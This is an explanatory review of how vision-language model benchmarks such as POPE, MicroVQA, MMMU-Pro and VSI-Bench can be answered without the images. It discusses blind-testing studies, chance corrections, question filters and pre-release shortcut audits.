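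Wrong labels also affect the balance. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. One picture was labeled as containing a laptop but showed only a mouse and a keyboard. A model that inferred a laptop from the other things on the desk would have received credit for it. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous questions, only about 43% of the answers were "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which had ranked first of 17 models by average F1, dropped to tenth.

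### Scores with most of the image missing

Lan and colleagues tested seven models without the images on 300 POPE questions, 149 of which have the answer "yes". The models scored near chance, but this doesn't show how well they could have guessed from the questions. Some models can't run without an image, so the researchers supplied a black picture, which makes "no" the truthful answer to a question like "Is there a chair in the image?" Answering "no" every time scores about 50% on a balanced test. When the researchers repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option, six of the seven models said "yes" to almost none of the questions.

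A vision-language model's image encoder divides a picture into patches and converts them into lists of numbers called image tokens. Lan and colleagues also deleted some of these tokens at random before they reached the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points of accuracy. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, showed no steady decline and were slightly more accurate with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them present.

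Lan and colleagues caution that the remaining tokens may still contain information about the deleted parts of the picture, because the encoder mixes information across patches before it produces the tokens. They therefore also blacked out parts of the picture itself, and they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

With three quarters of the picture black, however, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more than it did when tokens were deleted, dropping 18 points from 94% to 76%. Mixing in the encoder could explain part of this difference. Another likely reason is that random deletion leaves tokens from all over the picture, whereas the black area covered all but the bottom right quarter and could hide an object completely. The small loss from deleting tokens is therefore weak evidence that models can answer without seeing the object.

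### Removing only the object

To test this more directly, Lan and colleagues edited photographs that contain the object in the question. They blacked out either the object's exact shape or the whole rectangle around it. In a third test, they used an image-editing model to replace the object with an unrelated one and checked the results by hand, which gave them 117 usable photographs. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

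| Model | Original | Outline black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |

With the outline blacked out, all the models still said "yes" to at least two thirds of the questions. But a black shape in the outline of a dog is good evidence that the photograph contained a dog, and a person might reasonably answer "yes". Covering the whole rectangle hides this silhouette and lowers the "yes" rates by 10 to 31 points. It also hides some of the surroundings, and a black rectangle may suggest that something is behind it, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the silhouette alone.

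Replacing the object is a fairer test because the correct answer is clearly "no". The "yes" rates fell sharply but were still between 27% and 63%. With 117 photographs, each rate is uncertain by four or five percentage points. When "unknown" was also an option, the same six models wrongly answered "yes" to between 1% and 12% of ordinary questions about absent objects, so a general tendency to make this error can't explain the errors on the edited photographs.

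The edits also made the models less certain, even when their answers stayed the same. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers:

log P(yes) − log P(no)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The average margin was 4.56 for the original photographs, 2.20 with the outline blacked out and 1.05 with the object replaced. Blacking out the outline lowered the margin in 86% of cases. The models used the object's pixels, but the rest of the picture was often enough for them to keep answering "yes".

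### How the scene predicts the answer

Objects tend to appear in typical places. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, probably includes a sink. A model can therefore answer many questions about objects that are present by checking whether the object usually appears in that kind of scene. This shortcut needs both the question and the image, so the failure of a question-only or image-only baseline does not rule it out.

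Suppose a model says "yes" whenever an object suits the scene, without checking whether it is in the image. If 90% of present objects suit their scene but only 20% of randomly chosen absent ones do, the model gets 90% of the "yes" questions and 80% of the "no" questions right, for an overall score of 85% on the random version. If 90% of the absent objects in the adversarial version suit the scene, the model gets only 10% of the "no" questions right and scores 50% overall.

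The adversarial version therefore penalises this shortcut. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, Ovis2-8B scored 88.6% on it with the original labels and claimed to see only 8.8% of the absent objects. The model could not have done this by judging the scene alone. But the adversarial version changes only the questions about absent objects, so it doesn't test whether a model would stop saying "yes" to a present object if that object were removed from the image.

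*To See or To Please* (2026) measures how much a model relies on objects that occur together by how much its share of "yes" answers rises from POPE's random version to its adversarial version. For Pixtral-12B, the share rose by 12.5 points. Half of the questions ask about objects that are present, so if the answers to those stayed the same, the false "yes" rate on the other half must have risen by about 25 points.

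In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) had already removed objects from POPE's photographs without leaving silhouettes. They filled each gap with matching background and had annotators clean up shadows and other traces that would reveal the object, such as a cat's tail. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 93.9% of the questions about these objects before the edit and 61.4% afterwards. The second figure is close to its 63% in Lan and colleagues' replacement test, which suggests that silhouettes are not the main cause of its errors. The rate for Shikra, a model trained to locate objects, fell from 83.9% to 31.6%, so models differ greatly in how much they depend on the scene.

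BEAF also shows that a skewed split can hide poor performance. It has more edited photographs than originals, so 68% of its correct answers are "no". mPLUG-Owl2 was 69.1% accurate, less than a percentage point better than always answering "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B was 79.7% accurate, but it answered correctly both before and after the edit for only 32.6% of the removed objects.

Newer and larger models make similar mistakes when an object strongly implies one of its parts. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed essential parts, such as an airplane's engines, from objects in 118 photographs. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models recognised 93% to 98% of the parts in the original photographs. After the edit, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "not visible" 75.4% of the time, GPT-5.2 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6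 44.1%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% on an earlier benchmark with a weaker link between scene and object. Guo and colleagues conclude that stronger expectations cause more errors, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The error rate also depends on how researchers choose the photographs. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) covered objects in photographs and kept about 800 images in which every model they used for the selection still tended to mention the missing object. These images are useful for comparing remedies, but their error rates are a poor guide to how common the problem is in ordinary photographs.

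### A baseline without the object

An object-removed baseline would have caught this shortcut. This partial-input baseline keeps the question and the surrounding scene but removes the object being asked about. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check to filter its data. It removes one object from each COCO photograph, fills in the background, and looks for cases where the model still detects the object from context.

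To estimate how well a model can do on POPE from the scene alone, researchers would need to edit the photographs for both types of question. They would remove the object asked about from photographs that contain it, and another object of similar size from those that don't. If they edited only the photographs that contain the object, a model trained on the results could learn that any trace of editing means "yes". They would then score the answers against the original labels. Accuracy well above 50% would mean that the question and the scene often reveal the answer.

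In an easier version that needs no image editing, researchers could train a simple predictor on the name of the object in the question and COCO's labels for everything else in the photograph. The labels are an oracle input, but they exclude whether the object in question is present. If this predictor scored well on new photographs, the other objects would be enough to answer many of the questions.

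## Frontier models tested without their images

A frontier model can use general knowledge when tested without images, whereas the question-only models of 2016 learned little beyond what was in a benchmark's training questions. If a medical question gives a patient's age, symptoms and history, a doctor could often name a likely diagnosis without seeing the accompanying scan, and a frontier model may be able to as well.

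The model may also have seen the test questions and answers during training, because most benchmarks are public. A score obtained without images can therefore combine language priors, general knowledge, memorised answers and lucky guesses, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. This makes a benchmark harder to repair, because the right fix depends on the cause. Rewording a question may remove a language prior, but it won't stop the model from using general knowledge, and only new questions help against memorised answers.

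### Four models on six benchmarks

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported blind scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three are general: MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three are VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions).

They ran each model with the images and then without them, using the same prompts. Nothing in the prompts revealed that the images were missing. The MicroVQA prompt, for example, still told the model to answer based on the microscopy image. Asadi and colleagues call a confident answer about an absent image a mirage, and they define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

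accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The four models averaged 70% to 80% on this measure. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end. MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models with published counts answered 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without the images.

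Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result has fewer possible causes than the prompted models' scores. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, and part of the test set is private, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Such a small model probably also contains less medical knowledge than a frontier model. Most of its advantage must therefore come from patterns that ReXVQA's training and test questions share. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, but it reveals little about the radiologists, who presumably hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

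### Subtracting chance

The mirage score counts every correct blind answer as a sign that the text was enough, even if the model guessed. On a benchmark with four options per question and no shortcuts, a model without the images can only guess, and would score 25%. If it scores 70% with the images, its mirage score is 36%. On a yes/no benchmark like VQA-RAD, where guessing scores 50%, the same 70% would give a mirage score of 71%.

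Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies fixes this:

(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The result is zero in both examples. The correction depends on the number of options, which Asadi and colleagues give as four for MMMU-Pro and five for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often guessing would succeed on samples from the same benchmarks. Its figures fit about four options for MMMU-Pro and five for MedXpertQA-MM. The implied chance level for MicroVQA is about 22%, so some MicroVQA questions must have fewer than five options.

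The table shows corrected figures for the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published counts of correct blind answers. The correction uses a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro. Using 22% for MicroVQA would lower its corrected figures by two or three points.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
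|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
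| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

All nine corrected figures are well above zero, which still supports the central finding that these models get many answers from the text or from memory. But the images account for more of their success than the raw ratios suggest.

Gemini 3 Pro's raw mirage scores of 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM also contradict a claim by Asadi and colleagues. They say that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy gained from them, which would require every mirage score to be above 50%.

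The correction has a weakness because it assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't determine the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of five-option questions without the images and leaves the rest blank. The correction would treat most of its 30% score as luck. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of them. It also returned nothing for 38% with the images, so some of the blank responses probably had a technical cause. Gemini 3 Pro's low scores without images may also reflect refusals as well as questions it couldn't answer.

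### A filter that removes lucky guesses too

Asadi and colleagues then tried to clean three of the benchmarks with B-Clean, a method that runs several models without the images and deletes every question that at least one of them answers correctly. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it deleted 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of questions that don't require the image. If *n* models guess independently and each has a probability *c* of being right, the share of questions that at least one gets right is

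1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If three models guess at random, the chance that at least one answers a question correctly is 58% with four options and 49% with five. The rule therefore deletes about half of a multiple-choice benchmark even if the text contains no clues to the answers. It deletes more with each added model, and with ten guessing models it would delete 94% of the four-option questions.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their own blind results from five models:

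| Question format | Questions with a correct blind answer | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | about 0% |

The first two figures are lower than guessing would produce, probably because the models left some responses blank, declined some questions and tended to choose the same wrong options. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that little can be learned from the counts for these two formats. The open-ended count is more informative, because a model is unlikely to produce the right words by luck.

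The filter in the original study deleted well over the 49% to 58% of questions expected from guessing, so it did catch some that the models could answer from the text. The models also tended to be right on the same questions in two of the benchmarks, another sign that the text gave some answers away. If their successes had been independent at the blind accuracies in the table, the filter would have deleted 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 85% of MMMU-Pro, but it deleted 8 and 10 percentage points less. On MicroVQA, it deleted 77%, close to the 79% expected under independence, so there is little sign of a common set of questions that all three models could answer blind.

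*MMGist* has a stricter rule for deleting questions. Five small models each answer a question eight times without the image, and the question is deleted only if more than half of the 40 answers are correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This rule deleted 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Guessing rarely triggers it. Even if five models guessed independently and each repeated its guess all eight times, the rule would delete only about 10% of four-option questions, compared with 76% under B-Clean.

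The two filters also affected rankings differently. MMGist used its text-only filter with two others that removed very easy and faulty questions. Together they lowered average scores by 20 points but left the order of 27 models almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.98). Asadi and colleagues report that B-Clean changed the rankings on two of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping second and third place on both. The two models ended up only one or two points apart on about 400 to 500 questions, so luck could explain the new order. The change in the gap between them on MMMU-Pro is more substantial, as GPT-5.1 led by eight points before the filter and trailed by one afterwards.

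### Why GPT-5.1 scored below chance

With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA but 15.4% on the filtered version, which contains only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without images. On these questions, the model is wrong whenever it repeats the answer it gave without images. Its score is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but this doesn't mean that it would do better by ignoring the images.

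A model that never uses the image and always gives the same answer to the same text would get about 200 of 1,000 five-option questions right if they had no shortcuts. The filter would delete those 200, and the model would score zero on the other 800. A real model falls between this model and one that reads images perfectly. For example, on the remaining questions, the image might lead a model to the right answer 10% of the time, while the model repeats its wrong blind answer 63% of the time and picks at random from all five options 27% of the time. It would score 15.4%, since a fifth of the random picks would be right. Other mixtures would give the same score.

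*Seeing is Believing* (2026) introduces the prior adherence rate to measure this kind of repetition. Among the questions a model gets wrong without the image, the rate is how often it gives the same wrong answer with the image. Each model's own blind answers determine which questions count, since models can have different priors.

Repetition can't fully explain GPT-5.1's results, though. It got 586 MicroVQA questions wrong without the images. The filter deleted 346 of these because one of the Gemini models had been right, and kept the other 240. The published totals imply that, with the images, GPT-5.1 answered at least 148 of the 346 correctly (43%), but only 37 of the 240 (15%). Its blind answer was wrong in both groups, so the 240 questions must be harder in some other way. Some may have wording that would mislead all three models towards a wrong option. Others may have incorrect answer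 keys.

The filter therefore favours questions whose text is misleading, much as VQA-CP favours answers that were rare in training. Chance may also contribute, since a random guesser would score 15.4% or less on 240 five-option questions about 5% of the time. A second blind run on the same 240 questions would be a better reference point than 20%. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the filtering.

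### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers often look for questions that don't require an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scores lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro with this method than when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image. Their added instruction said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a written reason. It lowered scores in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, raised them in 5 and made no difference in 2.

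Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes cautious and relies on obvious clues, while a model that proceeds as though it had the image may also use less obvious patterns learned from similar questions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The added instruction changed several things at once: it revealed that the image was missing, called for a guess and a reason, and contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image. The comparison also included only one model.

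Whatever the cause, neither prompt contains any information about the image, so the extra correct answers can only come from the question, the options and what the model already knows. The higher score is therefore the better estimate of how well a model can do without the image. Asking a model to guess can lower its score and make a benchmark appear sounder than it is.

When tested without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM if the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the structure of these datasets, perhaps partly from leaked test questions. The name could also help simply by telling the model what kind of image to expect.

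Instructions can also affect whether a model answers at all. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images that didn't exist, without further instructions. On average, the frontier models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas.

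Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline when the image is blank or unrelated to the question. The models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of such inputs before training and 3–18% afterwards, and they stopped giving unsupported answers to blank images entirely. A model trained this way would score close to zero on a blank-image test of any benchmark, even one whose wording gives away every answer.

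A blind score is hard to interpret unless researchers report what the prompt said about the image and how they counted refusals and empty responses. To measure how much the text reveals about the answers, researchers should require the model to choose an answer. The best score from several prompts is then more informative than the score from any one of them. A test of whether a model notices that its image is missing should measure refusals instead of accuracy.

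### Mirages with the image present

A blind test can't show whether a model also ignores images it does receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. They asked each question with and without the image. They labelled a model's response to the image as mirage-like if it gave the same answer in very similar words both times, and as not mirage-like if it had objected when the image was missing.

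Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The training examples came in pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels, so the label couldn't be predicted from the topic alone. As a trivial baseline, they trained a classifier using only the words of the response.

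On VQA-RAD, the probes were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for the word-based baseline. On the other two benchmarks, the probes led by 1 to 12 points. Each test set had at most 100 examples, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. But the labels depend on how the model responded without the image, so this probe may only have detected whether the model had objected.

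Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two different causes. Sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it behaves as though it had formed a false image and answers from that. They measured how much the question raised Ovis's log-probability for the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" It rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, where mirage-like responses were still common. They infer that VQA-RAD's mirages mostly involve false images, but describe this as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational.

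The distinction may matter for training better models, but it matters less for interpreting a blind score, because a model that describes an X-ray it wasn't shown is still relying on the question and its memory.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Blind scores vary widely between benchmarks. Without images, MMGist's five models scored 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, six open models answering questions from 21 existing benchmarks scored 5% to 9% without images and 40% to 69% with them. Their mirage scores would be between 10% and 15%.

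The difference can't be due only to better questions, since AI2D is one of those 21 sources. In the second study, models write their own answers, which another model compares with the correct ones, so the models being tested can't eliminate implausible options or pick the right one by luck. On a benchmark with four options per question, a model that knew 56% of the answers and guessed the rest would get a blind score of 66.7%. The two studies also tested different models. MMGist used commercial models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and one open model, while the six in the other study are mostly small vision-language models, which may know less or handle a missing image poorly.

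*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* also controls for wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images. Three were based on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and one was based only on the image. Blind accuracy stayed between 1% and 10% on all four versions. On the version based only on the image, the six models scored 10% to 42% with the image and 2% to 4% without it. Harder questions lowered scores with images much more than blind scores, which had little room to fall.

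Ahmed and colleagues tested the same five models on both formats. The table gives the models' average accuracy on some of the benchmarks, leaving out questions with an empty response.

| Benchmark | Format | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Multiple choice | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Multiple choice | 41% | 43% |
| ReXVQA | Multiple choice | 61% | 74% |
| InfographicVQA | Open-ended | 34% | 88% |
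| DocVQA | Open-ended, almost all | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA | Open-ended, almost all | 9% | 84% |

Images added at most 13 points on these multiple-choice benchmarks and at least 54 points on the open-ended ones. Format explains only part of this gap, because open-ended questions prevent most lucky guesses but still let models answer from general knowledge. DocVQA and TextVQA require models to read text in documents and photographs, such as a date on a form, which general knowledge can't supply. InfographicVQA is also open-ended, but the models got a third of it right without the images, perhaps because infographics often present facts that appear elsewhere. The small gains on the medical benchmarks may also understate what images can contribute, because most of the models were limited to 128 output tokens, which cut off long answers.

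The newest frontier result comes from the open-ended benchmark in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its 522 questions are about things people infer from a picture or video without seeing them directly, such as why someone stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

GPT-6 Astra tried each question three times without the images and videos. It got 67 of the 522 right at least once, but only four right every time. Guo and colleagues attribute most of these successes to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it. At least one question gave away part of its answer by asking what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model suggested a flash flood and invented uprooted trees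 as evidence.

GPT-6 Astra could probably score higher than 6.6% from the text alone. The blind test's prompt included an instruction not to guess if the model lacked information, whereas Asadi and colleagues told their models that they must select an answer.

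## Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts before release

The tests on frontier models exposed shortcuts in benchmarks that researchers were already using. Repairing a benchmark already in use is awkward because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. Before release, designers can still easily rewrite a question, replace an image or drop an item. Brown and colleagues argue that designers should first try to game their own benchmark, and they propose a method for this called the Test-set Stress-Test.

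### What prompting misses

A model prompted without the image can use general knowledge, but it can't use that knowledge to predict patterns peculiar to one test set. For example, CV-Bench, a set of template-made questions about images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer, and whenever a keyboard is one of the two, it is the correct answer. VSI-Bench includes questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, and "clock" comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include it.

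Prompting a text-only model can make a flawed benchmark look sound. Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench when prompted this way, below the 34.0% scored by always giving the most frequent answer.

To test how easily a model picks up such patterns, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using other scenes, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. The model gained 19 points even when it saw no video, yet on a leaderboard its 20-point gain with video would look like an improvement in spatial understanding.

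Training a baseline on separate questions reveals patterns that those questions share with the test set. It can miss patterns specific to the test set, such as those created by which scenes the designers happened to sample or which questions they filtered out. Training on the test set directly is meant to catch these.

### How the stress test works

The stress test is a form of cross-validation, in which a text-only model answers each part of the test set after training on the other parts. With 1,000 questions and the usual five parts, this means training five models on 800 questions each and testing each on the other 200. The combined accuracy estimates how much of the benchmark a model can solve from text alone. Each question *x* also gets a bias score *s(x)*, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer when *x* was held out. On a question with four options, a score of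 0.25 is chance, while 0.95 means that the model was almost certain of the correct answer from the text alone. For a benchmark of about 3,000 questions, the procedure takes around 20 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracies come from the first version of the paper, and the last column gives the gains from a later revision.

| Benchmark | Prompted | After training | Gain, first version | Gain, revised version |
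|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33 points | 13 points |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31 points | 18 points |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 9 points | −1 point |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6 points | 4 points |
| MMStar | – | – | – | 5 points |

In both versions, the two benchmarks made from templates are by far the most exposed to shortcuts. But the gains are much smaller in the revision, and the gain on MMMU disappears, so the size of a gain can depend heavily on the details of the audit. A small gain also doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model may already know the answers from pretraining, as GPT-4o's blind score on MMMU showed.

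A language model's score doesn't show which patterns the model used. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on hand-made features such as the objects a question mentions and how often each object is the correct answer. The random forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench, where always giving the most common answer scores 43.1%.

On VSI-Bench's questions about the size of objects, the random forest scored 61.4% and relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training parts. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 centimetres and rarely differ from that by more than a few centimetres, so a model can answer without measuring anything. Ceiling lights average 72 centimetres but vary by 56, and questions about them got low bias scores. To reduce the bias, designers can drop questions about objects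 of standard size or look for scenes where the sizes differ.

### Removing the flagged questions

Brown and colleagues remove questions in small batches, starting with those that have the highest bias scores. After each batch, they retrain the predictor and compute new scores, because removing questions can change which answers are easy to guess for the rest. For example, if the answer to most counting questions is "2", removing many of the questions with that answer can make "3" the best guess. They stop when no remaining score exceeds a chosen threshold or they have removed as many questions as they are willing to lose.

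In the first version's case study, this removed 937 of 3,056 VSI-Bench questions, including 37% of the counting questions. The table shows how LLaVA-Video-7B did before and after.

| Model | Questions | With video | Without video | Lead with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | All | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
| Untrained | Remaining | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 points |
| Trained on 10,000 similar questions | All | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
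| Trained on 10,000 similar questions | Remaining | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 points |

Some of the drop in accuracy without video is automatic, because the procedure removes questions that a text-only predictor got right, including by luck. The filter that Asadi and colleagues applied to MicroVQA has the same flaw. The gap between accuracy with and without video is better evidence. It grew by about four points for the trained model and hardly changed for the untrained one, which had not learned the patterns.

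The totals also suggest that the procedure removed the right questions. If the scores are simple averages over questions, the trained model must have scored about 76% with the video and 73% without it on the 937 removed questions, so the video made little difference to those answers.

Removing questions makes a benchmark smaller and can leave some topics thinly covered. Designers can instead rewrite a question, rebalance its answers, or find a second image that changes the answer, as in VQA v2. Brown and colleagues prefer removal because rewriting can introduce new biases. Rerunning the audit on the rewritten questions would show whether they had new biases.

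### Objections to training on the test set

A model trained on a small test set can't raise its score by memorising answers, because it answers only questions it hasn't seen. A small test set is more likely to make the score too low, since the model may have too few examples to learn a pattern. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound on what a model could exploit.

Related questions can make the score overstate how well the text of a single question predicts its answer, though. Suppose a dialogue includes "Is the red car on the left?" and "Is the red car on the right?" If one is in the training parts and the other is in the part left out, the model can infer the second answer from the first. Designers can avoid this by keeping all questions about the same image or dialogue in the same part.

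Patterns found only in the test set can inflate scores even if nobody trains on the test answers. In VSI-Bench, training on the 10,000 questions from other scenes raised the score without video by 19 points, so anyone who uses the same templates can learn much of what the text gives away. Even purely accidental patterns can affect results, because developers choose between models by their scores on public benchmarks, which can favour a model that happens to suit a pattern.

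The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can remove legitimate knowledge from a benchmark. Refrigerators, for example, are about 150 to 180 centimetres tall, and a sensible person would use this fact when judging the height of one in a photograph. Brown and colleagues reply that any pattern, whatever its origin, is a shortcut if it makes the image unnecessary in a task meant to measure vision.

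This is convincing for a benchmark that claims to measure vision alone. It is less convincing for one meant to predict how well an assistant will do in ordinary homes, where most refrigerators are of typical height and a good assistant should use that knowledge. Reporting scores on both the full and the reduced set would serve both purposes.

### Questions that reveal whether they have an answer

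Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions to test whether a model declines when the image lacks the necessary evidence. The wording or the image alone can reveal that a question is unanswerable, just as it can reveal an answer. If it does, a model can decline correctly without checking the question against the image.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) audited three such benchmarks and their own new one, VAD-R. They gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the question alone, with its answer options if it had any, and recorded the model's internal activations. They then trained a small classifier on these activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using five-fold cross-validation.

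They report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, with ties counting as half. A classifier that has learned nothing gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%. For example, if three unanswerable questions have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answerable ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the unanswerable question has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%.

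AUROC can detect a pattern that accuracy misses. In the earlier example, "no" is correct for 95% of one half of the questions and 55% of the other half, so reading the question doesn't improve accuracy. But a model that gives "yes" a higher score in the second half has an AUROC of 77%.

| Dataset | Question and options | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 100.0% | 49.8% |
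| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| TUBench, general visual questions | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA | 50.9% | 53.2% |
| VAD-R | 48.1% | 47.2% |

The leaks come from how the designers made questions unanswerable. MM-UPD deleted options, which left traces in the text, and paired questions with images from a different source, which an image classifier could recognise. TUBench blanked out table cells, so any table with a blank cell belonged to an unanswerable question. In each of the first four rows, one classifier finds a strong pattern while the other is at chance, so an audit that tested only the text would have passed two of these datasets.

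To avoid such traces, VAD-R uses unedited photographs. A language model wrote candidate questions, and 30,386 passed an initial check. Next, He and Chen trained a question-only classifier and kept roughly the third whose type was hardest for it to predict. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them labelled unanswerable. A second model checked the questions labelled unanswerable against the photographs and approved only 926.

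This approval rate may be low partly because a wrong label also makes a question hard to predict. A filter that keeps the least predictable questions therefore tends to keep mislabeled ones, so designers who use such a filter should check the labels afterwards. When a person checked 100 questions from VAD-R's test set, 93 had fully correct annotations.

VAD-R's AUROCs of 48.1% and 47.2% are encouraging but don't rule out shortcuts. He and Chen calculated them on the 300 test questions, where chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about three points. A classifier trained on 240 questions at a time may also miss patterns that a larger sample would reveal. Their filter and audit both use activations from the same model, so activations from a different model might reveal clues that both missed.

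They filtered the questions once, with fixed thresholds. *judging by the cover* suggests that repeated filtering can work better. It describes an audit of a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, a text-only benchmark. The audit predicts the correct answer from surface features. Removing pairs in an order fixed at the start never brought its AUROC below 58.3%. Retraining the audit after every removal brought it down to 52.8%, with 476 of the 790 pairs left.

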